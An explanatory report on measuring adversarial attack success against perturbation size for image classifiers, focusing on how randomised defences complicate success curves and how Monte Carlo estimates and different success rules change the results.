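# Attack success against perturbation size: measuring randomised defences by Monte Carlo simulation

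## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and defences that use randomness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, for example by naming the animal in a photograph. To see how well a classifier resists such changes, researchers plot a success curve, which shows the attack success rate against the size of the change the attacker may make. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. Some defences use fresh random numbers every time they classify an image, so each point on their curve is a probability. Evaluators have to estimate it by running the defence many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

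The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made changes to ordinary photographs that the eye could hardly detect, and AlexNet, then a well-known image network, labelled every altered picture they displayed "ostrich". In the textbook case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the colour values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, another image network. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The change of label is odd because the two pictures are so similar, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*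 (2026) notes in its opening lines.

The direction of a change to the input matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers there are. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, each shift adds about 0.00007 to the sum, and together they add about 10.5. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so its effects cancel on average.

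### Measuring the size of a change

A norm turns a list of changes into one number, the perturbation size. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the root. The L∞ norm (L-infinity, or max norm) is the largest single change, whatever happens elsewhere. Take a picture of four grey pixels. One attacker changes them by 3, −4, 0 and 0 brightness steps, which gives an L2 size of √(9 + 16) = 5 and an L∞ size of 4. Another changes all four by 3, for an L2 size of 6 and an L∞ size of 3. Which change is smaller depends on the norm. (A less common measure, L0, just counts the altered pixels.)

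The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value of every pixel by up to eight steps. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 250 can rise only to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16 steps or fewer because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

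A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 is much tighter if the attacker spreads it evenly, at roughly 2.3/255 per value, but it also allows the attacker to shift a single value by half its range. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses both budgets, L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5, to test a randomised classifier on CIFAR-10. Neither norm measures what people notice, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) left better notions of visual similarity to future work.

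### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The distinction matters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack there may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They also ran attacks aimed at the label the network considered least likely.

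In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights and any defence around it. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows how it draws its random numbers but not which numbers it will draw next. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, separated score-based attacks, where the model returns a probability for each class, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the predicted class. They also counted transfer attacks as black-box. In these, the attacker builds the altered image on a substitute model and hopes that it fools the real one. This can work, but results vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues fed examples made for one digit classifier to another, error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

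*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) added a grey-box attacker, who knows the network but is unaware of the defence. A defence can perform very well against this attacker and still fail against one who knows the defence is in use.

### The attacks

Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which tells the attacker how the model's error measure (its loss) would respond to a small change in each input number. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step:

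x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. The attack changes every colour value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Later attacks split this change into smaller steps.

BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the step with a small step size and clips the result after each one so that it stays within the budget. MIM, the momentum iterative method, carries over part of the earlier gradients, which keeps the direction steadier from step to step; *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits momentum with making iterative attacks more effective. PGD, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but usually starts from a random point inside the budget:

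xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. (This is the L∞ version; for L2 the attacker follows the gradient itself and not its sign.) Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

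Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and proposed Auto-PGD (APGD). APGD starts with large steps, halves them when the loss is not rising enough, and then resumes from the best point so far. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks in a package called AutoAttack. In 13 of 49 tests on non-random defences, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy (the share of all test images still classified correctly under attack) to more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

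C&W and DeepFool look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, rather than the most damaging change within a fixed budget. C&W, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), combines two aims in one optimisation problem, keeping the change small and making the label wrong. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the minimal change that alters the label, and gives an example in which an image of a whale is classified as a "turtle" after a smaller change than FGSM needed.

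NES and SPSA are score-based black-box attacks. The attacker queries the model on many randomly perturbed copies of the image and estimates the gradient from how the loss changes.

None of these methods is certain to find an adversarial example where one exists. A low success rate can therefore result from a robust classifier or a poor attack, and randomness in the defence makes it harder to tell which.

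### Where the randomness enters

The simplest randomised defences alter the image before it reaches the network. Cihang Xie and four colleagues resized each picture to a random size and then padded it with a randomly positioned border. Cropping-Rescaling, which Sharad and colleagues tested, takes 30 random crops of the image and averages the network's predictions over them. Their own defence, Randomized Squeezing, shifts every colour value by a random amount and then smooths the picture or reduces its number of colours. A defence can also randomise the network's output. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) randomly scales the logits, the raw class scores from which a model computes its probabilities, to mislead attackers who rely on those scores.

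Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds separate random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label, or abstains if no label wins clearly enough. With few copies, the winning label can vary from run to run because the noise is random. Smoothing is notable because its vote supports a mathematical guarantee, a certified radius within which no attack can change the answer. Region-based classification is a similar method that uses 10,000 points drawn at random from a box around the image.

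Other designs randomise the model. A defence may keep a pool of trained networks and pick one at random for each input, or add noise to the weights of a single network.

Purification defences try to clean the image before it is classified. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, in the hope that the attacker's change disappears along with the noise. A similar defence uses an energy-based model, which scores how closely an input resembles the training data, and adjusts the noisy image to improve that score. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) attribute the randomness of both defences to the starting noise alone. This seems slightly inconsistent with their own description of DiffPure's clean-up as solving a stochastic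 differential equation, which usually adds fresh noise at every step.

### Why designers expected randomness to help

An iterative attack tunes thousands of tiny changes to an image to suit one exact computation, so the changes may fail if the computation differs next time. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) tested this by cutting the random padding to a single pixel, which left only four possible positions for the image. But examples from iterative attacks still transferred poorly from one position to another. Xie's team combined random resizing and padding with a network trained on adversarial examples, and came second in the defence track of a public contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

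Sharad and colleagues argue that randomness makes the attacker's search harder. An attacker needs only one change that works once to fool a fixed classifier, but fewer changes work for most of the random values a randomised defence might draw. Black-box attackers face an extra difficulty because the scores they use to estimate a gradient vary even when the image stays the same. Dong and colleagues found that randomised defences generally performed better against query-based attacks.

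Early work gave reasons to doubt randomised defences. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone without controlling angle or lighting, and found that a large fraction still fooled the network. A perturbation that still works after that may well work after a random resize. Goodfellow's linear model also supports this doubt, because adding noise that averages to zero does not change the perturbation's average effect on the model's output.

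Later tests against better-informed attackers mostly supported the doubts. Sharad and colleagues broke all three randomised defences they studied once the attacker knew the defence, although more randomness forced the attacker to use more iterations or larger changes. Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack two versions of three defences, one with fresh random noise and one that reused the same noise. Randomised smoothing was equally robust in both versions once the vote included about five copies, and the energy-based defence's robustness hardly changed. DiffPure's robust accuracy, however, was 88% with random noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. That gap could come from real protection or from an attack that works poorly under noise.

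An attacker can also exploit randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents a defence that alters the scores a model returns, but rejects a randomised version for practical use because an attacker could send the same image repeatedly until two outputs differed, and learn from the difference.

### One altered input, many outcomes

A classifier without randomness always gives the same label to the same altered image, so one test is enough to show whether the image fools it. A randomised defence can give the same image different labels on different runs. In this report, a draw is one run of the defence on one image, and the error probability p is the chance that a single draw gives the wrong label. Without randomness p is always 0 or 1, but with a randomised defence it can also be anything in between.

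Suppose the altered panda has p = 0.4. An evaluator who tests it once has a 40% chance of recording a successful attack. Two evaluators who each test it once will disagree 48% of the time, even though the image and defence are the same. Sharad and colleagues concluded that it no longer makes sense to speak of a set of adversarial examples for such a classifier. They ran each experiment 200 times to estimate each image's success rate, and found that on handwritten digits the error probabilities spread out from 0 and 1 as they added randomness.

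Averaging over a whole test set hides much of this. Croce and Hein evaluated randomised defences five times each, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was always below one percentage point. A steady 20% could mean that a fifth of the images always survive or that every image survives one draw in five, and retrying would help an attacker only in the second case. The way evaluators re-test also matters. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that re-testing saved images from an earlier attack on purification defences gave substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported.

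Randomness also makes the perturbation sizes on the curve's horizontal axis less reliable. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops on or just past the decision boundary, where a slightly different random draw can flip the label back. For this reason, Croce and Hein dropped FAB, the smallest-change attack in their package, when they tested randomised defences.

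## How the curve is built for a classifier that always gives the same answer

If the classifier has no randomness, the evaluator can build the curve by counting. For each test image, they need to know whether the classifier got the original right and, if so, how large a change it took to make the answer wrong.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Take an attack A that turns an image x into an altered copy A(x) within the budget ε. C(x) is the label the classifier gives, y is the correct label, and # means "the number of". For a test set of N images, Dong and colleagues define robust accuracy as

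robust accuracy = #{i : C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ} / N

and the success rate of an untargeted attack as

ASR = #{i : C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ} / M

where M is the number of images the classifier labels correctly before any attack. An image that was wrong from the start cannot count as a success, so it drops out of the success rate altogether. It still counts towards N and lowers robust accuracy at every budget. (For targeted attacks they divide by N and count every image that ends up with the target label.)

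If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy, M/N, multiplied by (1 − ASR). Two defences can therefore score similarly on one measure and very differently on the other. When Dong and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using BIM with a budget of 8/255, a network trained on PGD examples kept a robust accuracy of 48.3%, and a certified defence called Convex kept 34.3%. Their clean accuracies were 87.3% and 66.3%, so the attack success rates were about 45% and 48%. Most of the gap in robust accuracy came from Convex's lower clean accuracy.

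Other researchers use a different denominator. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks, divides by all test images and counts an image that was misclassified before any attack as a success at distance zero. Its success rate is therefore one minus robust accuracy, and it starts above zero. It helps to check the denominator before comparing published success rates.

### A ten-image example

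Suppose a test set has ten images and the classifier labels eight of them correctly. An attack fools it on all eight, with minimum distortions of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255 under the L∞ norm. At a budget of 4/255 the attack succeeds on five of the eight, an ASR of 62.5%. Three of the ten images are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 30%. At 8/255 the attack succeeds on six, so the ASR is 75% and robust accuracy is 20%.

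| Budget (1/255) | Images fooled | ASR (of 8) | Robust accuracy (of 10) | Success rate as Cinà and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 5 | 62.5% | 30% | 70% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 14 | 8 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The eight distortions are enough to fill in any other row without running the attack again. If dᵢ is the minimum distortion for image i, then

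ASR(ε) = #{i : dᵢ ≤ ε} / M

which is the cumulative distribution of the minimum distortions. Plotted, it is a staircase that climbs by one-eighth at each distortion, and by two-eighths at 2/255, where two images fall together. With thousands of images the steps are too small to see.

Many papers report only one point on this curve, or only the median distortion, which is roughly the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Either choice loses a lot of information. If the last two images needed changes of 90 and 140 instead of 9 and 14, the median and the success rate at 8/255 would stay the same.

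### Finding the minimum distortion

C&W looks for the smallest change directly, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z(x′)ᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Z(x′)ᵢ, 0)

where Z gives the raw class scores. The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second measures how far the correct label leads its nearest rival, and falls to zero once a rival catches up. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attack tries different values of c to find a good one. For their curves, Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Appendix for: Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, ran this optimisation for 100 iterations. They gave DeepFool at most 100 iterations and stopped it as soon as the label changed. Each attack leaves the evaluator with one distance per image, and sorting those distances gives the whole curve.

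FGSM, BIM and PGD work within a fixed budget, so a single run shows only whether that budget was enough. Searching for each image's minimum budget separately takes less computation than running the attack on every image at every budget along the axis. The usual method is a line search followed by bisection. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 for L∞ attacks, double the budget after a failure and halve it after a success, until they have one budget that fails and one that works. They then repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half where the attack fails at the lower end and succeeds at the upper end.

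For the example image with a minimum distortion of 6, the attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8, so the minimum lies between 4 and 8. The attack then succeeds at 6 and fails at 5, 5.5, 5.75, 5.875 and 5.9375. After these ten runs, the evaluator knows the minimum to within one-sixteenth of a brightness step.

Cinà and colleagues also limit the search to ten runs. They allow each attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one pass through the network, either forward to get an answer or backward to get a gradient. An even split gives each run 200 queries, or about 100 gradient steps. A finer search would therefore weaken the attack at each budget. Dong and colleagues avoided this trade-off by running white-box BIM for 20 iterations at every budget they tried, so the total computation grew with the length of the search.

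### Why the curve never falls

An altered image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255. A success at 4/255 therefore counts as a success at every larger budget, so the curve never falls as the budget grows.

A fixed-budget attack run afresh at each budget has no such guarantee. At 8/255, FGSM's single step may jump over a narrow region where the label is wrong and land where it is right again. BIM can also fail, because Dong and colleagues set its step size to 0.15 times the budget in most experiments, so the attack follows a different path when the budget is larger.

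*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats any fall in success as the budget grows as a sign that the attack is probably flawed, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make a smaller change. A curve built from only the smallest successful perturbation for each input can never fall, so it cannot reveal this flaw. To check for it, an evaluator has to run the attack separately at several budgets and compare the raw results.

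Erratic success can also throw off the search. Suppose an attack works at 3/255, fails at 4/255 and works again at 8/255. Doubling from 1/255 skips the success at 3, and the bisection then looks only between 4 and 8. The recorded distortion belongs to an altered image that really does fool the classifier, but it is larger than it needed to be. (With a randomised defence the same budget can pass on one run and fail on the next, which makes bisection less dependable still.)

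Many attack implementations return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one fooled the classifier with a smaller change. Cinà and colleagues put a wrapper around the network that monitors every query and saves the best image so far. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack's code runs to the end without making further progress.

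### How far to extend the curve

Carlini and colleagues advise extending the horizontal axis until success reaches 100%. With no limit on distortion, any attack should reach that level, since it can replace the image with one from another class. For some norms, it is easy to estimate the distortion at which robustness must end. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median distortion above that is impossible.

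The attacker's success rate with the grey square is not quite 100%, because the classifier has to give the square some label, and images that belong to that class still count as correct. A budget of 1.0 removes this exception, since the attacker can then turn any image into any other.

A curve that levels off early is therefore evidence that the attack is flawed. If success in the ten-image example had stayed at 75% up to 128/255, the attacker could still have turned either of the last two images into a grey square. Unless the classifier happens to give the grey square the right label, the attack has missed a successful change, perhaps because of a coding error, poor settings or an uninformative gradient. An evaluator who stops the axis at 8/255 cannot tell this case from one in which the attack first succeeds on the last two images at 9/255 and 14/255.

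Cinà and colleagues found real attacks that level off in this way. In their CIFAR-10 tests, one library's version of the BB attack fooled the classifiers on only 42.9% of images under L∞, even with no limit on the budget. DeepFool under L2 reached 98.6% in one library and 84.9% in another. Reaching 100% is only a minimum requirement, because an attack can do so with changes far larger than necessary. For attacks with no budget limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distortion instead of the success rate.

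### A lower bound on success

An attack can miss the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on the true one at every budget, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. The measured curve alone doesn't show how far these bounds are from the true values. For example, if a better attack could fool the classifier on the sixth image with a change of 4 instead of 6, the success rate at 4/255 would be 75%, not 62.5%.

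If the evaluator keeps the best result for each image, putting in more effort or adding more attacks can never lower the measured attack success. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack on each image, rather than the attack with the best average. Two attacks that each fool half the images might together fool all of them, although in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result.

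### Measuring the gap to the best known curve

Nobody knows the true curve for a large network, but an evaluator can run many attacks and keep the smallest distortion that any of them finds for each image. Cinà and colleagues use this combined result as their yardstick. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models, attacked on the full test set, and four ImageNet models, attacked on 5,000 images. (They give the total as 815 experiments, but their own breakdown of 510 and 140 adds up to 650.)

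Their score compares areas under the robust accuracy curve, since a stronger attack pushes the curve down and leaves less area beneath it. The area runs from zero to ε₀, the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero robust accuracy. With ρ as the clean accuracy,

local optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the best known curve)

An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. (The formula as printed has ρ(ε₀), which would be zero, in place of ρ, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.) An attack's global optimality is its average score over several models.

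In the ten-image example, each image that starts out correct adds a strip to the area, one-tenth high and as long as its distortion. If the eight distortions are the smallest known, their area is 41/10 = 4.1, and the area of the full box is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. A weaker attack might need distortions of 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 on the first seven images and fail on the eighth, which counts as 14 because the area stops there. Its area is then 5.1, and its score is (11.2 − 5.1)/(11.2 − 4.1) = 6.1/7.1, or 86%.

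Failing on the hardest image did not lower the weaker attack's score, because the cut-off is the best known distortion for that image. The score also depends heavily on how hard that one image is. If it needed a change of 140 instead of 14, the box would be ten times as wide and the same weak attack would score 99%. Attacks that score in the high nineties can therefore still differ noticeably at small budgets, which are usually the ones people care about.

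Even so, the benchmark clearly separated good attacks from bad ones. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the best global optimality was 97.6%, for a version of APGD that targets several wrong labels in turn. Ordinary APGD scored 97.5%, FGSM 62.9% and the faulty BB 32%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so its high score is good evidence that line search and bisection can compete with direct minimisation. No attack reached 100%, so each missed some smaller changes that another attack found.

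The choice of software mattered almost as much as the choice of attack, so a paper that says only "we used APGD" doesn't tell readers which version produced its curve. Under L1, which measures the sum of all the changes, APGD's original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version started each run from five random points instead of one, and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 39.1% under L∞ against 97% for another library's version with a different loss.

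### Choosing attacks to approach that curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, took this further by asking which combination of attacks gets closest to the best known curve for a given number of queries. They call that curve the attack frontier and use essentially the same area score, which they call the Attack Optimality Index. They collected 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images per model. They used 17 of the models to choose the combinations and the other 13 to test them.

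Scionis and colleagues' pool has seven attacks that minimise distortion directly, including a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. Most can restart from random points, and all can target particular wrong labels. Each run gets up to 1,000 queries. A simple procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever run would raise the average score most per added query. They saved the resulting combinations at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Average scores on the 13 new models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points from those on the models used for selection, so the choices carried over well.

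Scionis and colleagues compared their combination with Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one budget and no distances, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. With 12,000 queries, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack's area score on all 13 new models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞.

At the single budget that AutoAttack normally uses, the picture is less one-sided:

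| Norm | New models on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well | Mean difference in robust accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The L2 result is convincing because it holds on both measures. Under L∞, there is little reason to prefer the new combinations if only one budget matters, especially as AutoAttack never needed more than 6,691 queries. The area scores also slightly favour the new method, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the combinations, which excludes AutoAttack. Drawing AutoAttack's curve as straight lines between ten points can also misstate its area, and most of the L∞ differences are under half a percentage point.

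Changes in the rankings are a better reason to measure whole curves. Dong and colleagues had already seen the curves of two defences cross. When Scionis and colleagues ranked their models by AutoAttack's results at different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by area instead, using a Defense Optimality Index. This divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary best defence, which takes for each image the largest distortion that any model in the pool required. The index avoids the choice of a budget, but rankings still depend on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under L∞ fell into the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2.

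Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving work by using the fact that more queries can only lower a defence's estimated curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one. This correctly predicts how the two would compare at 12,000 queries each, but it does not settle which defence is truly more robust, because a stronger attack could lower the established defence's curve too.

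The same caution applies to the frontier, which is only as good as the attacks in the pool. All seven attacks rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain steps with no usable gradient. Against such a defence, every attack in the pool could fail for the same reason, and each would still score close to 100%.

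## What counts as a successful attack when the answer varies

An evaluator measuring an attack's success rate against a randomised defence has to decide how to count an altered image that fools the defence on about four draws in ten (an error probability p of 0.4). Several rules are reasonable, and they can produce very different curves for the same attack and defence.

### Four success rules

Suppose the defence classifies M images correctly before the attack. For altered image i, let πᵢⱼ be the chance that one draw gives label j. The error probability pᵢ is then the sum of πᵢⱼ over all the wrong labels.

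The simplest rule averages the error probabilities:

single-draw ASR = (1/M) · Σ pᵢ

The single-run success rate is the share of attacks that will succeed, on average, if the system runs the defence once on each image and acts on the answer. A website that screens each uploaded picture once works this way, as does DiffPure, the diffusion-based purification defence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, point out that purification defences like DiffPure take their answer from one random run, whereas randomised smoothing samples many times.

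Majority-vote success counts an image only if some wrong label is more likely than the correct one:

majority-vote ASR = #{i : maxⱼ≠ᵧ πᵢⱼ > 1 − pᵢ} / M

This rule suits a defence that takes a vote over many draws, as randomised smoothing does. The formula is exact only for a vote with an unlimited number of draws. A vote over 100 noisy copies can still change from one run to the next, so the vote has its own error probability.

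An operator might also worry about images that fool the defence fairly often without winning the vote. A threshold rule counts any image for which one wrong label is at least as frequent as a chosen value α:

threshold ASR = #{i : maxⱼ≠ᵧ πᵢⱼ ≥ α} / M

Setting a threshold for the error rate makes sense in a safety review, where the operator decides in advance how often a wrong answer is tolerable. *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) set α to 0.3 and also counted any wrong majority vote as a success.

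Finally, an attacker may be able to submit the same image k times and need only one wrong answer. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter is in this position. If every attempt uses fresh random numbers, the defence gets all k right with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

repeated-attempt ASR = (1/M) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

With k = 1, this is the single-draw average. As k grows, it approaches the share of images with a nonzero chance of fooling the defence.

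For example, three altered images might have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, with all the errors on each image falling in one wrong class.

| Error probability | Single draw | Majority vote | Threshold, α = 0.3 | At least one error in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | fails | fails | 65% |
| 0.4 | 40% | fails | succeeds | 99% |
| 0.9 | 90% | succeeds | succeeds | almost 100% |
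| Attack success rate | 47% | 33% | 67% | 88% |

The result for the last image depends on the assumption about the wrong class. If the errors were spread evenly over nine wrong labels, each of the ten labels, including the correct one, would come up 10% of the time. The attack would fail under both the majority-vote and threshold rules, even though nine out of ten draws would still be wrong.

The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between two defences. For example, one defence might have p = 0.4 for every altered image, while another always fails on 40% of the images and never on the rest. The single-draw attack success rate is 40% for both, and for the second defence it stays at 40% under the other rules. For the first, with one wrong class per image, the success rate is 0% under the majority-vote rule, 100% under the threshold rule and 99% with ten attempts.

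### Effects on the curve

Suppose that the error probability of one image rises with the budget, again with a single wrong class:

| Budget (1/255) | Single draw | Majority vote | Threshold, α = 0.3 | At least one error in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | fails | fails | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | fails | fails | 89% |
| 6 | 45% | fails | succeeds | 99.7% |
| 8 | 70% | succeeds | succeeds | almost 100% |

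An attacker with ten attempts succeeds more often at a perturbation size of 4/255 than an attacker with one attempt does at 8/255, so retrying can substitute for a larger change to the image.

Under majority-vote and threshold success, each image still has a minimum distortion, so the evaluator can still use the staircase curve if they can estimate the label frequencies well enough. Under the other two rules, an image contributes a fraction of a success at every budget, so there is no single distance at which the attack starts to work. The evaluator has to estimate p separately at each budget.

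Retrying also raises the curve at zero perturbation. If a randomised defence misclassifies an unaltered image 2% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 50 attempts is 64%. An evaluator who reports success over repeated attempts should therefore apply the same rule to unaltered images, to separate the attack's effect from errors the defence makes anyway. The same problem affects M, the count of correctly classified images, because the defence may classify an unaltered image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next.

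### A game with one submission per image

Sharad and colleagues defined the success rate through a security game, a method from cryptography that specifies what an attacker may do and what earns a point. In their game, "evasion under chosen-sample attacks", the attacker receives a set of test images, the budget ε, a number of submissions N and as much of the classifier's code as the threat model allows.

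The attacker can ask for the classifier's label on any image, as often as they like. To score, they must submit an original image, an altered copy and, in a targeted attack, the label they want. They can submit each original only once. The game then runs the classifier on the altered copy and awards a point if the label is the desired one and the change is within the budget. After N submissions the game ends, and the success rate is n/N, where n is the number of points.

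Without randomness, this is the ordinary success rate. If the classifier or the attack is random, n/N is itself a random variable. An attacker who submits the three example images once each would get one of four results:

| Result of one game | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 52.8% | 38.2% | 3.6% |

The average over many games is 47%, the same as the single-draw figure, although no single game can produce it. In their own experiments, Sharad and colleagues calculated this average by adding up the estimated error probabilities of 100 images.

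They limited the attacker to one submission per original image to prevent double counting. Changing a few pixels of a successful image will probably give another successful image, and they thought the attacker should get credit for only one. With a randomised classifier, the limit also stops the attacker from trying again after an unlucky draw. The attacker can still measure p for several candidate images beforehand and submit the best one, but a lucky answer during that search doesn't count as a success.

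The untargeted version of the game is flawed because it awards a point when the classifier's label for the altered copy differs from its label for the original, rather than from the true label. If the classifier mislabels an unaltered image 10% of the time, always with the same wrong label, two draws on that image will disagree 18% of the time. An attacker could score 18% by submitting the original unchanged. Checking against the true label would reduce this to 10%, the classifier's error rate on the unaltered image.

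Sharad and colleagues call a defence effective if it greatly lowers the attacker's success rate at the same budget, or if the attacker needs a much larger budget to reach the same success rate. On a plot of success rate against budget, the curve moves down or to the right. Their definition doesn't specify how to compare success rates that vary from game to game, so in practice the evaluator has to compare averages.

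### Submitting the same image again

Lucas and colleagues studied an attacker whom this game excludes, one who sends the same altered image repeatedly until the defence misclassifies it. The attacker needs to see only the label each time. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness of randomised defences the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

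Their argument compares a randomised classifier with a copy that uses the same random numbers every time. If p is the probability that the randomised classifier gets an image right, the probability that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ. (This corresponds to (1 − p)ᵏ in the repeated-attempt formula, where p is the probability of a wrong answer.) The fixed copy never changes its answer, so the attacker gains nothing by retrying. They conclude that pᴺ cannot exceed the accuracy of the fixed copy.

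Averaged over the possible seeds, a fixed copy of the classifier withstands repeated attempts better than the randomised one, but this isn't true for every image and seed. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its sequence of random numbers, so fixing the seed fixes the whole sequence. If the randomised classifier gets an image right 60% of the time, the fixed copy always gets it right for about 60% of seeds and always gets it wrong for the other 40%. The randomised classifier has only a 0.6% chance of getting through ten attempts without an error, compared with an average of 60% for the fixed copy. But if the defender happens to choose one of the bad seeds, the attacker succeeds on the first attempt and on every later one. Over a large test set, lucky and unlucky results should mostly cancel out.

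The pᴺ comparison also assumes that the attacker uses the same altered image against both versions. An attacker could instead look for a change that works with the random numbers from the fixed seed, if they know the seed, or try a series of different altered images if they don't.
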